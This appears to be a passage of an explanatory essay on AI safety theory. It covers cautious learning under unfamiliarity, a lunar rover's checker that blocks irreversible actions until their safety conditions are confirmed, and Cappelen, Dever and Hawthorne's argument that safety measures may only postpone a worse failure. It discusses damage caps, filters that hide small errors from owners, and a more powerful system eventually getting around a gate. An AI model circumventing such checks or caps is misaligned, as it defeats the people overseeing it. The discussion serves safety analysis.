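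Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts on the first one it sees can have infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner can't find out whether acting would help without risking a disaster, so it may have to do nothing forever. Their method brings the average shortfall towards zero when situations are drawn at random from a fixed range. But the trusted region is larger for longer runs, so neither the loss from one action nor the total has a fixed cap.

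A designer can also treat irreversible actions differently from others. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes software that checks plans an AI model writes for a lunar rover. The software allows an irreversible action only if the rover has confirmed that all the conditions for doing it safely are true. A weaker rule that blocked an action only if a check had shown a condition to be false would let the rover act without checking.

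The software took no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials with reliable observations. In the hardest trials, every plan with an irreversible action contained a fault and every entry in the rover's records was false. This is strong evidence that the check works without a good planner, though it still depends on the sensors and on someone having listed the right conditions in advance. Checking also takes effort, and the rover may have to stop before reaching its goal.

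### Could preventing small failures make the last one worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can be harmful even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

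- An AI system will eventually have a serious failure.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

If all four claims are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle. They don't extend it to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

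One reply is to deny that a serious failure is certain. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety requires precision while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Another reply is to consider later failures as well as the first. If a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still worth doing. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless, but they think the future of AI is much less certain.

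In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objects that it overlooks pausing development, the main proposal of many people who worry about AI. A pause stops AI from becoming more powerful, so it doesn't fit the paper's premise that safety measures lead to a more powerful AI at the time of the first failure. Another commenter accepts that the paper's argument applies to their own proposed alignment methods.

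A cap on total damage would invalidate the premise that failures keep getting worse as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a failure today would cost $10,000, and the possible cost doubles every year. A filter that catches small errors postpones the first failure by ten years, so it costs $10.24 million instead. With a hard cap of $50,000, the delay adds at most $40,000 to the cost of the first failure, and ten more years of useful work could easily be worth that.

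Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to that point. They define a serious AI failure as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a cap that kept the harm from all AI systems below that level would also defeat their premise that such a failure is certain.

They are sceptical of measures that limit damage, partly because undoing harm is much harder than causing it. That objection is weaker against a cap, which withholds the means of doing harm in advance and so leaves nothing to undo. Their other main objection is harder to answer. Fallible people have to build and maintain any safeguard, so none can be perfectly reliable. If a gate holds for ten years and a more powerful system then gets around it, the gate has delayed the failure until a system could do more damage, much as chalk helps a climber get higher before falling.

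The same thing happens if the owner raises the cap after every year in which nothing goes wrong. A filter that hides small errors makes this more likely, because the owner sees a perfect record and the developers have fewer mistakes to learn from. The developers can avoid some of this by recording every error the filter blocks and training on them. The owner can also require more than a clean record before raising the cap.
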